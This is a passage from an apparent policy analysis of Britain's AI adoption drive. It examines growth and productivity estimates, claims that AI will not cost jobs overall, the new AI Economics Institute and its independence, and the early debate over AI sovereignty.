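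The consultancies' estimates range widely too. EY, which also advises companies on technology, thinks AI could add £50 billion by 2030 (Ingham, 2026, *EY lifts UK growth forecast to 1.6 per cent on AI investment*), slightly below the government's lowest figure. The central estimate in Public First's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, a report for Microsoft, is £550 billion by 2035, or about 1.7 points a year for ten years. BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology* multiplies the same three factors as the OECD economists but takes its exposure figures from a different study. Estimates that use the same formula can still differ, and the two reports commissioned by companies that sell AI contain some of the highest figures.

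### AI in the 2026 growth figures

Some of Britain's growth in 2026 appears to come from AI. GDP grew by 0.4% in the second quarter, and the information and communication sector contributed almost half of that, according to Reuters' *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy’s performance* (2026). Output in computer programming and consultancy rose by 3.7%, after rising by 3.8% in the quarter before. Investment in computer hardware also rose sharply.

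This growth came mainly from supplying AI and the equipment it runs on, whereas Reeves's pledge is about using AI. A new data centre adds to GDP during construction, even if no British business ever uses its computers.

Even the link between AI and investment is uncertain. In *AI and growth*, Allas (2026) sorted official investment data by how likely each type of spending was to involve AI. Spending "probably" related to AI grew by 13.7% a year between 2022 and 2025, but accounted for only about 13% of the total increase in investment outside housing. Two-thirds of the increase was in spending "possibly" related to AI, such as most software. Allas thought it too early to call AI a major cause of the recovery, and found little evidence so far that it was raising productivity across the economy.

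The OBR expects productivity to accelerate first in the industries that produce AI and later in those that adopt it. Its figures for output per worker fit the first half of this only loosely:

| Industry | Average yearly growth, 2016–19 | Average yearly growth, late 2024 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Professional, scientific and technical | 1.1% | 3.7% |
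| Hotels and restaurants | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Construction | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Finance and insurance | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Productivity growth sped up in IT and professional services, as it should if AI is helping, but it also sped up in hotels, restaurants and building firms, which are less exposed to AI. Finance is one of the most exposed industries, and most British financial firms already use AI, yet its productivity growth almost stopped. These figures make it hard to argue that wide adoption is behind the recent improvement elsewhere, though they cover too short and volatile a period to show that AI has failed in finance.

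In December 2026, EY (2026) raised its forecast for UK growth that year from 0.9% to 1.6% and said that sectors rapidly adopting AI were driving 53% of that growth. The significance of that figure depends on the size of those sectors. If they make up half of the economy, 53% is only slightly more than their proportionate share. Some of them would have grown without AI.

### What businesses report

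In the government's 2026 survey, 64% of businesses using AI reportedly saw no immediate effect on their operating costs. But a business can become more productive without cutting costs, for instance by taking on more clients with the same staff. Adoption had also doubled between the two rounds of the survey, so about half of the businesses using AI in 2026 had probably started within the previous year.

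Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about a longer period, the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect from AI on productivity. The question was about sales per employee, which can miss some benefits. If a firm uses AI to work faster and passes the savings on through lower prices, its sales per employee may not rise.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5 points a year. That is more than twice the OBR's figure for Britain but well short of the growth needed to reach £120 billion by 2030. American executives were the most optimistic, expecting 2.25% over three years.

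The small effects so far are roughly in line with how much workers use AI. British workers spent about 2.6% of their working hours using generative AI in early 2026. If it made them 30% more productive during those hours, as in the OECD calculation, total output would be about 0.8% higher, or around a quarter of a percentage point a year over the three years or so since ChatGPT appeared. That 0.8% would be most of the gain Acemoglu expects over a whole decade, so either his estimate is too low or workers are saving less time than the experiments suggest.

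An effect of that size would be very hard to detect in the national statistics. In September 2026 the ONS published a new method for estimating hours worked, which mainly changed how it accounts for annual leave. According to the OBR, this raised estimated growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. That 0.6-point revision is three times the effect the OBR expects from AI. It also brings Britain's productivity growth after the financial crisis closer to that of similar countries, which weakens Reeves's claim that the UK had the sharpest slowdown in the G7.

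### Whether the gains are still to come

People who expect large gains from AI often argue that the gains will come late because firms must first reorganise. They usually cite electricity as an example. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big improvements came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

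An insurer could have a similar experience with AI. If it gives its claims staff a chatbot, they write letters faster, but each claim still waits for the same approvals. To settle claims sooner, the insurer has to decide which ones software can handle, change its checks and retrain its staff. It pays for all this before it sees much benefit, so its productivity may fall at first.

The argument is plausible for Britain, where most use of AI is recent and shallow. But supporters can also use it to explain away any disappointing result by saying that firms need a few more years. The executives' forecast offers a partial test. If AI has not noticeably raised productivity at their firms by about the end of 2028, the delay will be longer or the gains smaller than the executives expected.

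A better test would be whether productivity grows faster at firms that have reorganised around AI than at those that have only bought subscriptions. Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, since Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms are more likely to use AI in the first place. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge studied how adoption varies with management quality and, for similar reasons, declined to claim that AI raises productivity. Researchers would need to follow the same firms before and after they reorganised.

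If the lag argument is right, it also weakens the case for judging the pledge by how many firms use AI. The government could reach first place in the G7 by persuading many more firms to try a chatbot, while most of the growth still depended on a smaller number of firms redesigning their work.

Higher productivity may not bring an equal rise in output. The executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by only 0.8% over three years. The rest of the 1.4% productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. DSIT applies its productivity gain to all forecast GVA, which in effect assumes that those workers find equally productive jobs elsewhere. If they don't, Britain could get the productivity growth Reeves wanted but much less than £120 billion of extra output.

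## The claim that AI will not cost jobs overall

Shortly before the Mais lecture, the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson told Sky News that embracing AI would not reduce the total number of jobs. He said past "big shocks" such as the industrial revolution had changed the types of jobs people did, but "You don't see job losses overall" (*UK Chancellor Rachel Reeves prepares to commit to AI drive*, Press Association, via AJ Bell). Tomlinson also cited official forecasts that the number of jobs would rise over the next five years. Such forecasts are weak evidence about AI because they depend heavily on population growth and usually assume that unemployment returns to a normal level.

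He accepted that some employers would hire less. If AI let a company take on "six or seven" people instead of ten, he said, the other three would have "new opportunities to go to".

Reeves was more guarded in the lecture. She said there would be "bumps in the road" and that she understood people's fears for their jobs. She promised "new and better jobs" but did not promise that AI would create as many as it removed. By November the government was making a narrower claim. In *Employment* (Fookes and Western, 2026), a written parliamentary answer, Andrew Western of the Department for Work and Pensions said there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today" and that the government was monitoring entry-level jobs. The evidence supports Western's claim about the present better than Tomlinson's claim about the eventual outcome.

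Tomlinson's claim is about net employment, the jobs AI creates minus those it removes across the whole economy. Gross losses count only the jobs removed. If AI removes 200,000 office jobs and leads to 210,000 new ones in care, construction and software, net employment rises by 10,000 and Tomlinson is right. But 200,000 people have still lost their jobs, and many of the new ones may be in other towns or need different skills.

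A study that Yotzov and colleagues cite similarly found that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20–50% and raised demand for freelance machine learning programming by 24%. Few translators can switch to programming. The economist Daniel Susskind (2025) argues that people worry too much about the number of jobs and too little about how technology changes the nature of those jobs.

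### Why new jobs might replace the old ones

The argument for Tomlinson's claim is that firms using AI produce more per worker, so they can cut prices, raise wages or make higher profits. People spend the extra income, other employers hire staff to meet the demand, and displaced workers take those jobs before prolonged unemployment does them lasting harm. AI may also create new kinds of work. Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026) concludes that the net effect on jobs depends on the balance between these forces and job displacement, and on how quickly firms adopt AI.

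History supports Tomlinson on the total number of jobs. *The Economics of Work and Technology* (Susskind, 2025), a lecture at Gresham College, points out that the spinning jenny and the power loom did not leave large numbers of people unemployed. But those machines took over particular physical tasks and left people with everything that needed language or judgement, and AI can do a growing share of that work too. If AI learns new tasks as fast as employers invent them, extra spending will create work for software instead of people. Defenders of the historical argument can reply that AI still does only part of most jobs, and that people will go on paying for human carers, builders and teachers. The past cannot settle this, because no earlier machine could do so many different things.

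There is still little evidence that AI has raised British productivity, though Batten (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, found some indication of it in data on UK industries. If AI raises productivity only slightly, fewer workers are likely to lose their jobs, but there will also be little extra income to pay for new jobs. The worst case for employment is a tool that can replace a worker but is hardly any better or cheaper, such as an automated phone line that replaces a receptionist and keeps callers waiting. The receptionist loses their job, and neither the firm nor its customers have much more money to spend.

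British executives expect AI to raise productivity at their own firms by 1.9% over three years and to cut employment by 1.4%, according to Yotzov and colleagues. Job cuts would account for roughly three-quarters of the productivity gain, compared with half in the four-country average. To keep all their staff, these firms would need to sell about 1.9% more, but their forecasts imply a rise of only about 0.5%. For total employment not to fall, other employers would have to create as many jobs as these firms cut.

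AI may well create some jobs that the executives could not account for, in firms that do not exist yet and in businesses where customers spend the money they save. A family that pays less for a solicitor may buy a better kitchen, which creates work for a fitter who will not know that AI contributed to it. But some of the savings will go abroad, for instance in fees to American AI companies, and nobody has measured how much will be spent in Britain.

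The three people in Tomlinson's example also need vacancies to apply for. In April 2026 the ONS reported 711,000 vacancies, the fewest since 2021, and 74,000 fewer employees on payrolls than a year earlier (Pound Sterling Live, 2026). In November the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) noted signs that the labour market was stabilising. Five days later Clare Lombardelli, a deputy governor of the Bank, still described it as "stuck in low gear" (Norman, 2026). A weak labour market makes it harder for anyone AI displaces to find a new job, even if AI did not cause the weakness.

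### How long the transition takes

In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* estimated that AI could eventually displace between 1 and 3 million British jobs. It put the peak at between 60,000 and 275,000 a year, compared with an average of about 450,000 job losses a year over the previous decade. It forecast that unemployment would rise at first, until new demand for workers offset the losses.

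The reassurance depends on a slow transition. At 275,000 jobs a year, displacing 3 million would take about 11 years. If the same losses came over five years, they would average 600,000 a year, more than doubling the usual number of job losses.

According to the institute, how quickly AI displaces workers depends on how quickly it is adopted, so the G7 pledge makes Tomlinson's assurance harder to keep. Faster adoption brings forward both the productivity gains and the job losses, but people do not necessarily retrain or start companies any faster. An opinion article on PoliticsHome argues that if ministers believe AI will be an "industrial revolution in a decade", they should expect disruption on a similar scale.

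Employment grew in the long run after the industrial revolution, but the power loom impoverished hand-loom weavers over several decades, so the precedent offers workers little reassurance. Narayan, the AI minister, has warned that Britain must avoid repeating the painful transition workers went through then, according to *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026).

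### What British employers report

Few British businesses say AI has changed how many people they employ. In the June 2026 round of the ONS Business Insights and Conditions Survey, about half of businesses said AI had had no effect on their headcount. Reductions were most common among medium-sized businesses, at just under 7%. Of the businesses using AI to improve their operations, 63% reported no change, 6% a decrease and 1% an increase. Most of the rest were unsure or said the question did not apply.

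Decreases therefore outnumbered increases by six to one in that group, though both were rare. Decreases may be becoming more common, since Bank Underground reported in January that 4% of AI-using firms had reduced headcount, but it covered a slightly different group. These figures are shares of businesses, so they do not show how many jobs were lost.

Businesses report effects on particular roles more often than changes in headcount. Over half of those using AI to make visual content said it had affected creative or design roles, and 41% of those using machine learning to process data said it had affected administrative or clerical roles. These effects could include changes to people's tasks as well as job cuts.

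The other main British source is the Decision Maker Panel, the Bank of England's monthly survey, which supplied the British part of a four-country study by Yotzov and colleagues. Researchers choose firms with 10 or more employees at random and recruit their senior executives by phone. About 2,000 firms answered the questions on AI, and 89% of British firms reported that AI had not affected their number of employees over the previous three years.

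| Who answered | AI's effect on jobs at their firm, past three years | Expected effect on jobs, next three years | Expected effect on productivity, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK executives | −0.14% | −1.4% | +1.9% |
| US executives | −0.09% | −1.2% | +2.25% |
| Executives in all four countries | about zero | −0.7% | +1.4% |
| US employees | slightly positive | +0.5% | +0.9% |

The expected cut of 0.7% is an average across all four countries. British executives expect a cut twice that size, while German and Australian executives expect much smaller effects. The rise of 0.5% comes from a survey of about 3,000 people in the US, so it is fairer to compare it with the 1.2% cut that American executives expect. There is no equivalent figure for British employees. Executives know more about hiring plans than most of their staff, which is a reason to give their answers more weight.

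British executives have also become more pessimistic. In early 2025 they expected AI to cut jobs by 0.8% over three years, and less than a year later they expected 1.4%. That would be about 460,000 jobs across the whole British labour force of about 33 million, though the true equivalent is lower because the panel leaves out the smallest firms. The largest expected cuts are in wholesale and retail (2%) and in hotels and restaurants (1.8%), where many young people find their first jobs.

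The averages are rough because executives chose from five broad answers. Yotzov and colleagues counted every cut of more than 5% as 7.5%, so a firm that expected to halve its workforce counted the same as one that expected to lose 8%. If a few firms are planning drastic cuts, the survey understates the losses.

However, employers have overestimated AI's effect on jobs before. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), an international survey, found that 32% of participants in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations within a year. In 2026 only 14% said it had, though 39% expected a reduction in the following year. The British panel has a good record of forecasting its firms' employment a year ahead, but those forecasts covered changes from all causes combined and mostly predate widespread use of AI.

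### Jobs that employers never advertise

Tomlinson's own example shows how surveys can miss job losses. A company plans to hire ten people, starts using AI and hires seven. It makes nobody redundant and never advertises the other three jobs. Its headcount has risen, so a manager looking at the payroll could truthfully say that AI had not led to any reduction. Both surveys ask about the effect of AI, so a careful manager would compare the payroll with what it would have been without AI. But that means guessing at plans the company may never have written down.

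British executives who expected AI to reduce jobs at their firms said that about two-thirds of the cuts would come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more staff leaving. The figure is imprecise because Yotzov and colleagues asked only a sixth of the British sample, and within that sixth only the firms that expected cuts.

Surveys can also miss losses at other firms. If a publisher starts translating its catalogues with AI, its headcount stays the same, but the translation agency it used to pay may close and drop out of the survey. Surveys also miss new companies that exist because of AI, which biases the results in the opposite direction.

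Employers can also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since investors may prefer to hear about new technology rather than weak sales. In October 2026 Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts in an efficiency drive that involved AI. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those jobs would have survived without AI.

### Young people and the fall in hiring

If firms cut jobs mainly by hiring less, the damage should appear first among people looking for their first job. Youth unemployment was already above 16% when Reeves gave her lecture. *BoE deputy signals more hikes in ‘low-hire, low-fire’ dynamic* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that Lombardelli warned in November that headline employment figures were hiding young people's difficulties in a "low-hire, low-fire" market. People who have jobs mostly keep them in such a market, so total employment can look healthy while school leavers and graduates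 struggle to find work.

The best-known evidence that AI is responsible comes from the US. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues estimated in 2025 that generative AI had reduced employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16% relative to other workers. They allowed for events that affect a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales. But a Danish study from the same year found almost no effect of chatbots on employment or earnings up to 2024.

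The evidence is weaker in Britain. Bank Underground's *Canaries in the column?* (2026) examined the fall in UK vacancies, which have nearly halved since their 2022 peak, and found the evidence that AI is transforming hiring "considerably more tenuous than the headlines suggest". The post also discusses a rival explanation by Lambert and Schindler, who argue that remote working has made it harder for people to start their careers. Trainees are harder to teach over video calls than in person, so firms may prefer to hire people with experience.

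The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. Vacancies began to fall in 2022, and a year later only about 12% of businesses in BICS used any AI. AI cannot explain the early decline, though it may be adding to it now. The House of Commons Library treats the slowdown as a broad trend rather than a direct result of AI, according to Workplace Insight's *AI will either save work or destroy it apparently*.

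Taxes are another possible cause. Employers' national insurance, a tax on wages, rose in April 2025, and some firms on the Decision Maker Panel said they had cut jobs as a result. Employment growth held steady at around 2.1% among firms that had not cut jobs because of the tax rise. eWeek's *Bank of England Governor Reckons AI Unlikely to Cause 'Mass Unemployment'* reports that some economists also blame minimum wage increases for making firms cautious about junior staff.

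The tax and AI may both be responsible for the same unfilled post, because software that does part of a junior employee's work becomes better value when the employee becomes more expensive. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing junior jobs within the same firm. Higher taxes would affect a trainee accountant and a trainee electrician alike, but AI should mainly affect the accountant.

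### Unions, employers and the Bank of England

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, wants an AI workforce strategy that assesses the effects on each sector. It has also called for more spending on skills by government and employers, retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, and more generous social security for those facing redundancy, according to Hyphen's *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities* (2026). These demands make sense even if Tomlinson is right that AI will not cost jobs overall, because a redundant administrator still has to pay the rent while looking for one of the new jobs.

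The Labour MP Neil Duncan-Jordan also worries about lost tax revenue. A company that replaces employees with AI stops paying national insurance for them, so he has suggested an equivalent charge for each AI agent that takes over a person's tasks. Duncan-Jordan told PoliticsHome that Tomlinson dismissed the idea, saying robots are not employees.

Employers' expectations vary widely. In autumn 2025 one in six told the CIPD (2025), the professional body for human resources, that AI would reduce their headcount. A year later 52% of chief financial officers in a Deloitte survey of large British businesses expected cuts, according to The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026). Opinion probably shifted over the year, but the surveys also covered different groups. The CIPD surveyed 2,019 senior HR professionals and other decision-makers across the economy,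 while Deloitte surveyed finance chiefs at large companies. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives at larger firms also expected bigger cuts.

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has been gloomier than Tomlinson. He said in December 2025 that AI was likely to displace workers even as it made Britain more productive, and that it could interrupt the supply of junior staff who later fill senior posts, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Threatens to Displace Workers, Bank of England’s Bailey Warns* (2025). But he thought mass unemployment unlikely. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Bank was planning to model a severe AI shock, including the loan defaults that large job losses might cause. Central banks model severe shocks to prepare for them, so the plan does not mean that the Bank expected one.

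The government has commissioned several studies on AI and jobs, but a Whitehall source told PoliticsHome that none was "for external consumption". Outsiders therefore cannot check whether this research supports ministers' assurances. The new AI Economics Institute could publish evidence on AI and jobs.

### Evidence that would refute the claim

Tomlinson gave no date by which new jobs would make up for lost ones, so he could respond to net job losses in any year by saying that the recovery was still to come. His reference to official forecasts suggests a five-year limit, which would run to early 2031.

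The employment rate, the share of working-age people who have a job, is a better test of the claim than the number of jobs, which can rise simply because the population grows. The rate was 75.0% between December 2025 and February 2026. There would be strong evidence against the claim if the rate fell for several years while the economy kept growing, the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI can do much of the work, and other occupations did not expand enough to compensate. In a recession, by contrast, output would fall too, and jobs would also disappear in occupations that AI hardly affects.

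A fall in graduate hiring would show a serious loss for graduates that is not visible in total employment. It would not refute the claim on its own, since employment could rise among older workers or in other industries. Records of how long displaced workers stay unemployed and what they earn afterwards would test whether they move into the new jobs.

The executives' forecast allows an earlier check. If firms cut employment by 1.4% by about the end of 2028 and nobody else hires those workers, the employment rate will be about one percentage point lower than otherwise. If the rate holds steady despite the cuts, other employers will have hired enough people to offset them, as Tomlinson predicted. An ordinary downturn could also lower the rate by a point, so economists would have to compare occupations exposed to AI with the rest before attributing a fall to AI.

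## The AI Economics Institute

The government plans to find out how AI affects jobs and productivity mainly through the AI Economics Institute, an internal research body. Reeves promised it in the Mais lecture and launched it at the AI Adoption Summit on 8 June 2026. By early December it had a chair, a work programme and several data agreements, but it does not appear to have published any research.

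In March Reeves said the institute would "closely monitor" AI's effects on productivity and the labour market, so that the government could act quickly to protect working people. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), describes it as a joint research organisation of the Treasury and DSIT that collects and analyses evidence on AI's economic effects and builds models and scenarios of what could happen next. It does not set policy. The institute took over DSIT's Future of Work Unit and that unit's projects.

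Reeves modelled the AI Economics Institute on the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems for dangers. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it carried out the first government evaluations of such systems before and after release, according to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*. Like its model, the new institute is a specialist team inside government that mixes civil servants with outside experts and has some freedom to work quickly.

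Their evidence is very different, however. Security researchers can test how a model responds to a dangerous request. Because economists cannot observe the same British economy both with and without AI, they have to rely on records from businesses, tax officials and AI companies.

### Simon Johnson's argument about technology

The chair is Simon Johnson, an MIT professor and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics for research into how institutions shape national prosperity (Wong, 2026, *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem*).

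In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Johnson and Daron Acemoglu argue that new technology does not automatically raise wages. Workers gain when it gives them new tasks or makes their skills more valuable, and when they have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the profits. Employers, engineers and governments influence both through their choices.

An accountancy firm, for example, could have AI do its trainees' bookkeeping and hire fewer trainees. Or it could give the trainees AI tools to advise small shops that couldn't otherwise afford an accountant. Both choices would count equally towards the G7 pledge. If Johnson is right, Britain could become the fastest adopter and many workers could still end up worse off.

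He expects the first outcome unless something changes. In July he told Wong that the likely "default" was for AI to replace many people in routine jobs, including white-collar workers at the start of their careers. Traders Union's *UK AI institute chair warns companies are using AI* reports his view that companies use AI mainly to cut staff. Few British businesses say they have done so yet, so his institute could test this claim.

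One objection to Johnson's argument is that a single firm may have little choice, because it could lose its customers if it keeps everyone while rivals cut prices by replacing staff. Governments have more room to act, through taxes, training and the tools they buy, but they would need to know which uses of AI create work. The institute's research questions include the conditions for "pro-worker AI". Johnson also leads a new prize for British organisations that help workers adapt to AI or use it to create jobs, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*.

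### What businesses and AI companies agreed to share

The UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026) lists 37 businesses as signatories, four more than in the press release for the launch. They include BT, HSBC, Rolls-Royce and National Grid. The signatories agreed to share aggregated data on their use of AI, which may cover what they use it for, how they support their staff and how they are redesigning their work. They also agreed to meet again after six months, around 8 December 2026, to review progress.

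The agreement lets firms decide what to share, and the government does not expect them to share anything sensitive or proprietary. A company that had stopped hiring graduates because of AI could keep its promise by describing only its training courses. The signatories are not typical of British business, since most are large and at least ten sell software or computing services. techUK signed to show its support for the institute.

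Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a separate joint statement with the government. They promised "close collaboration" and said they would share insights about AI use across the UK, building on what they already publish. The government was to set up a working group with them by the end of June. The statement does not specify any dataset, delivery date or required level of detail. The institute also inherited an arrangement with LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, for data on skills and the labour market.

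### What usage data adds to surveys

Researchers could use the AI companies' records to answer questions that surveys handle badly. When a business tells the ONS that it uses AI, its answer depends on what the manager knows and what they count as AI. A chatbot company records what its users ask for and when, so it can sort requests by task and find, say, that British users in law moved from shortening emails in January to drafting contracts in June. It can also see whether people hand over a whole task or work through it with the chatbot. The records include employees who secretly use free accounts, whom a survey of managers would miss.

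Anthropic already publishes some analysis of this kind in its Economic Index, a research project described in Enterprise AI World's *The Anthropic Economic Advisory Council Offers Expertise Regarding AI's Impact*.

The government acknowledged in the founding paper that each company sees only its own customers. If a thousand solicitors switch from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI's data will show a fall in legal work and Anthropic's will show a rise, although the solicitors use AI as much as before. Combining data from several companies would solve that problem.

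Usage records also do not show what happens after the user closes the chatbot, including whether the solicitor took on more clients, went home early or lost a job. To find out, researchers would need to link AI use to other records, such as HMRC's payroll data. If some translation agencies started using AI heavily in the spring, for example, payroll records could show whether they employed fewer people by the autumn than similar agencies that used it less.

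The institute plans to explore links between public and private data, but the business agreement covers only aggregated and anonymised figures, which will not allow a comparison like that. Researchers could still compare whole industries or regions, but the results would be less convincing because industries differ in many ways besides their use of AI. More detailed records would raise serious privacy questions, and the institute has promised to set legal, ethical and security standards for the data it holds.

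### The work programme

The UK government set out the institute's research agenda in *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), a prospectus published at the launch. The institute will build dashboards that show other departments how AI adoption is changing across regions, industries and types of worker. It will study why some firms adopt AI faster and more deeply than others, what happens to their productivity, and how the gains are divided between wages and profits. It will also help the ONS with measurement problems. For instance, ordinary output figures may miss the gain when AI allows an architect to produce a better design for the same fee.

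The modelling work will involve the Bank of England, the AI Security Institute and the Government Office for Science. It will test how far forecasts of AI's effects depend on assumptions such as how easily displaced workers find other jobs.

Reeves told the summit that AI could add up to £140 billion to output, but her officials wrote in the accompanying prospectus that evidence of any effect on firms or the whole economy "remains limited", and that existing models tended to rely on untested assumptions.

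*Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) suggests widening the research further. It argues that almost all economic studies of AI look at how much more people could produce, and few consider what the extra output would be for. The prospectus mentions new products and consumer demand, but most of its questions are about firms and workers. An AI tool that diagnosed an illness earlier could matter a great deal to patients while barely changing the productivity figures.

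### Changes since the launch

Six weeks after the launch, Burnham broke up DSIT, one of the institute's two parent departments, and the Cabinet Office replaced it as a parent of the institute. The UK government's page on the AI minister, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists the institute in his Cabinet Office portfolio, shared with the Treasury. Narayan is also responsible for AI adoption across the economy as a minister in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so he promotes adoption while helping to oversee the body that studies its effects.

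Reorganisations of this kind create a lot of uncertainty for civil servants, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. This one came just as the AI Economics Institute needed to recruit. The founding paper promised a director, a chief economist and an advisory board drawn from universities, business and labour market institutions. As of early December, the government does not appear to have named any of them or said how many people work there.

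Healey has kept the institute and, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina on 31 August, confirmed a plan to open it to cooperation with other G7 countries. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* limits this cooperation to sharing information and evidence "where it is in our interest", and mentions no country that has agreed to take part. The plan could help with the adoption pledge, because G7 statistics offices still ask businesses different questions about AI. If the institute persuaded them to use the same few questions, it would be much easier to tell where Britain ranks.

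In October, Healey promised £10 million a year to lead the UK's work on how AI will reshape jobs and industry, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not name the institute alongside that figure, but the description closely matches its remit. If each researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, £10 million would pay for 100 people, or fewer once the institute has bought data and commissioned outside studies. That is a substantial research team, but it is still small beside the AI Security Institute, which received an extra £120 million in the same package, as much as the economics institute would get in 12 years.

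### Whether it is the first of its kind

The government calls the institute the first government-backed body of its kind in the world. Reeves made a broader claim at the summit by leaving out "government-backed". Whether the institute is the first depends on how narrowly one defines "of its kind".

Italy's AI4I is a national AI institute with €20 million a year in government-backed funding, according to ISED's *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a Canadian government publication. It develops AI for industries such as carmaking and aerospace and does not study the economy. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named Federal Reserve task force* describes a US Federal Reserve advisory group on productivity and jobs in an economy changed by AI. Its subject is closer to that of the AI Economics Institute, but it is a group of advisers rather than a standing research institute.

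The strongest challenge to the claim comes from Germany, whose labour ministry opened an AI observatory in 2020 to study the technology's effects on work and society. The British institute has a wider economic remit, which includes growth, trade and company profits, and it has a formal agreement with the largest AI developers. It may well be the first government institute to combine these, but governments were studying AI's effects on workers years earlier.

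Demand for such bodies is growing. In July more than 200 researchers and economists, including 15 Nobel laureates and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, called on governments and technology leaders to create policies and institutions to deal with AI's economic impact, as BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026) reported.

### Independence from ministers

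The institute's researchers could probably reach conclusions that ministers dislike, such as that faster adoption is destroying graduate jobs and has done little for productivity, but ministers might not let the public see them. The government has said only that the institute will publish "selected analysis" where this supports open debate, and hasn't explained who will select it. The research agenda must also follow the government's policy priorities, and the founding paper justifies the institute's autonomy by the need to work quickly, not by any need to disagree with ministers.

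Other bodies that study the British economy have more protection:

| Body | Who chooses the questions | What it publishes | Main sources of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economics Institute | The institute, guided by government priorities | Selected analysis | Government records, data that companies volunteer |
| ONS | Its statisticians, after consulting users | Regular official statistics | Its own surveys, some of them compulsory, and tax records |
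| OBR | Parliament sets its main tasks in law | Its forecasts, by legal duty | Official statistics and information from departments |
| University centres | Researchers, within the limits of their funding | Whatever they choose | Public data, their own surveys, data that others agree to share |

The OBR shows how a legal duty to publish can bring out findings that a Chancellor trying to promote growth would not choose to publicise. *Budget delivers large increases in spending, tax and borrowing*, its verdict on Reeves's first Budget, found that her extra borrowing would raise growth temporarily but leave output unchanged in the medium term.

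A university economist is freer still, but may never get access to confidential tax records. The institute could be more useful than either if it had access to government data and had to publish all its research within, say, three months of completing it. Ministers could then prepare a response but could not suppress the findings.

### Independence from AI companies

The AI companies could also limit what the institute learns by not sharing data. Unlike the ONS, the institute apparently has no power to require answers. Ministers may hesitate to press the companies for records they would rather keep, because the government needs their help elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are giving a new government laboratory for biological security up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models.

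AI companies are also competing with the institute to hire economists. Anton Korinek, a prominent specialist in the economics of AI, now leads research at Anthropic, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026). Charles Jones, who co-leads the Federal Reserve's advisory group, has taken leave from Stanford to join Anthropic's research arm. Google DeepMind employs the economists Jacobs and Imas, whose *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026) assessed 11 policies for managing disruption from AI. Young researchers at the institute might be reluctant to offend companies that could later employ them.

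The companies don't necessarily want only good news. Anthropic has published a scenario in which unemployment reaches 12%, and 18% among "cognitive" workers, while the economy grows by 15.4% a year. Such scenarios are alarming, but they also present the product as extremely powerful. The companies, and a government that has promised growth from adoption, might be more embarrassed if AI turned out to be popular but not very productive. The institute could investigate this largely with ONS and HMRC data, which the companies do not control.

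Johnson offers some protection. He has a reputation and a career outside government, and has already been more pessimistic about jobs than the ministers who appointed him. If they suppressed an important finding, he could resign and say why. Once it exists, an advisory board with union members and academics could also object.

On 30 November the government published a four-page letter from the AI Security Institute to Burnham, dated the day before, according to EconoTimes' *GOV.UK Publishes Four-Page AI Security Institute Letter to Burnham* (2026). Ministers could likewise publish advice from Johnson's institute, although its founding paper does not oblige them to.

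## AI sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology

The government depends on American AI companies for much more than economic data. These companies make most of the AI that British firms and public bodies use, so the quickest way to raise adoption is to buy more from them. But Reeves also promised to protect British interests through AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use and shape AI without depending too heavily on foreign states or companies.

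Reeves described three options in the Mais lecture. Britain could leave AI to other countries, whose values might differ from its own. It could leave AI to the market and let "a super-wealthy few" decide who took the risks and who got the rewards. Or it could follow its own course, with the state backing British companies and shaping the technology in the common interest.

Reeves chose the British course, which could range from banning foreign models to putting a little money into start-ups. She narrows it down by distinguishing a "sovereign wall", where Britain would try to make every part of the technology itself, from a "sovereign edge", where it would become so good at a few parts that other countries needed them. The Sovereign AI unit's *From investment to sovereignty* rejects the wall because Britain could miss out on the best foreign breakthroughs.

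MPs on the science and technology committee asked Kendall to define sovereign AI capability, assess how much of it Britain had and explain how to track it. In her letter of December 2025, Kendall defined it as Britain having "what it needs to become a global leader in AI", including the infrastructure to develop and run AI at home and companies that could compete with established ones. She listed the government's spending, but did not assess Britain's current capability or explain how to track it.

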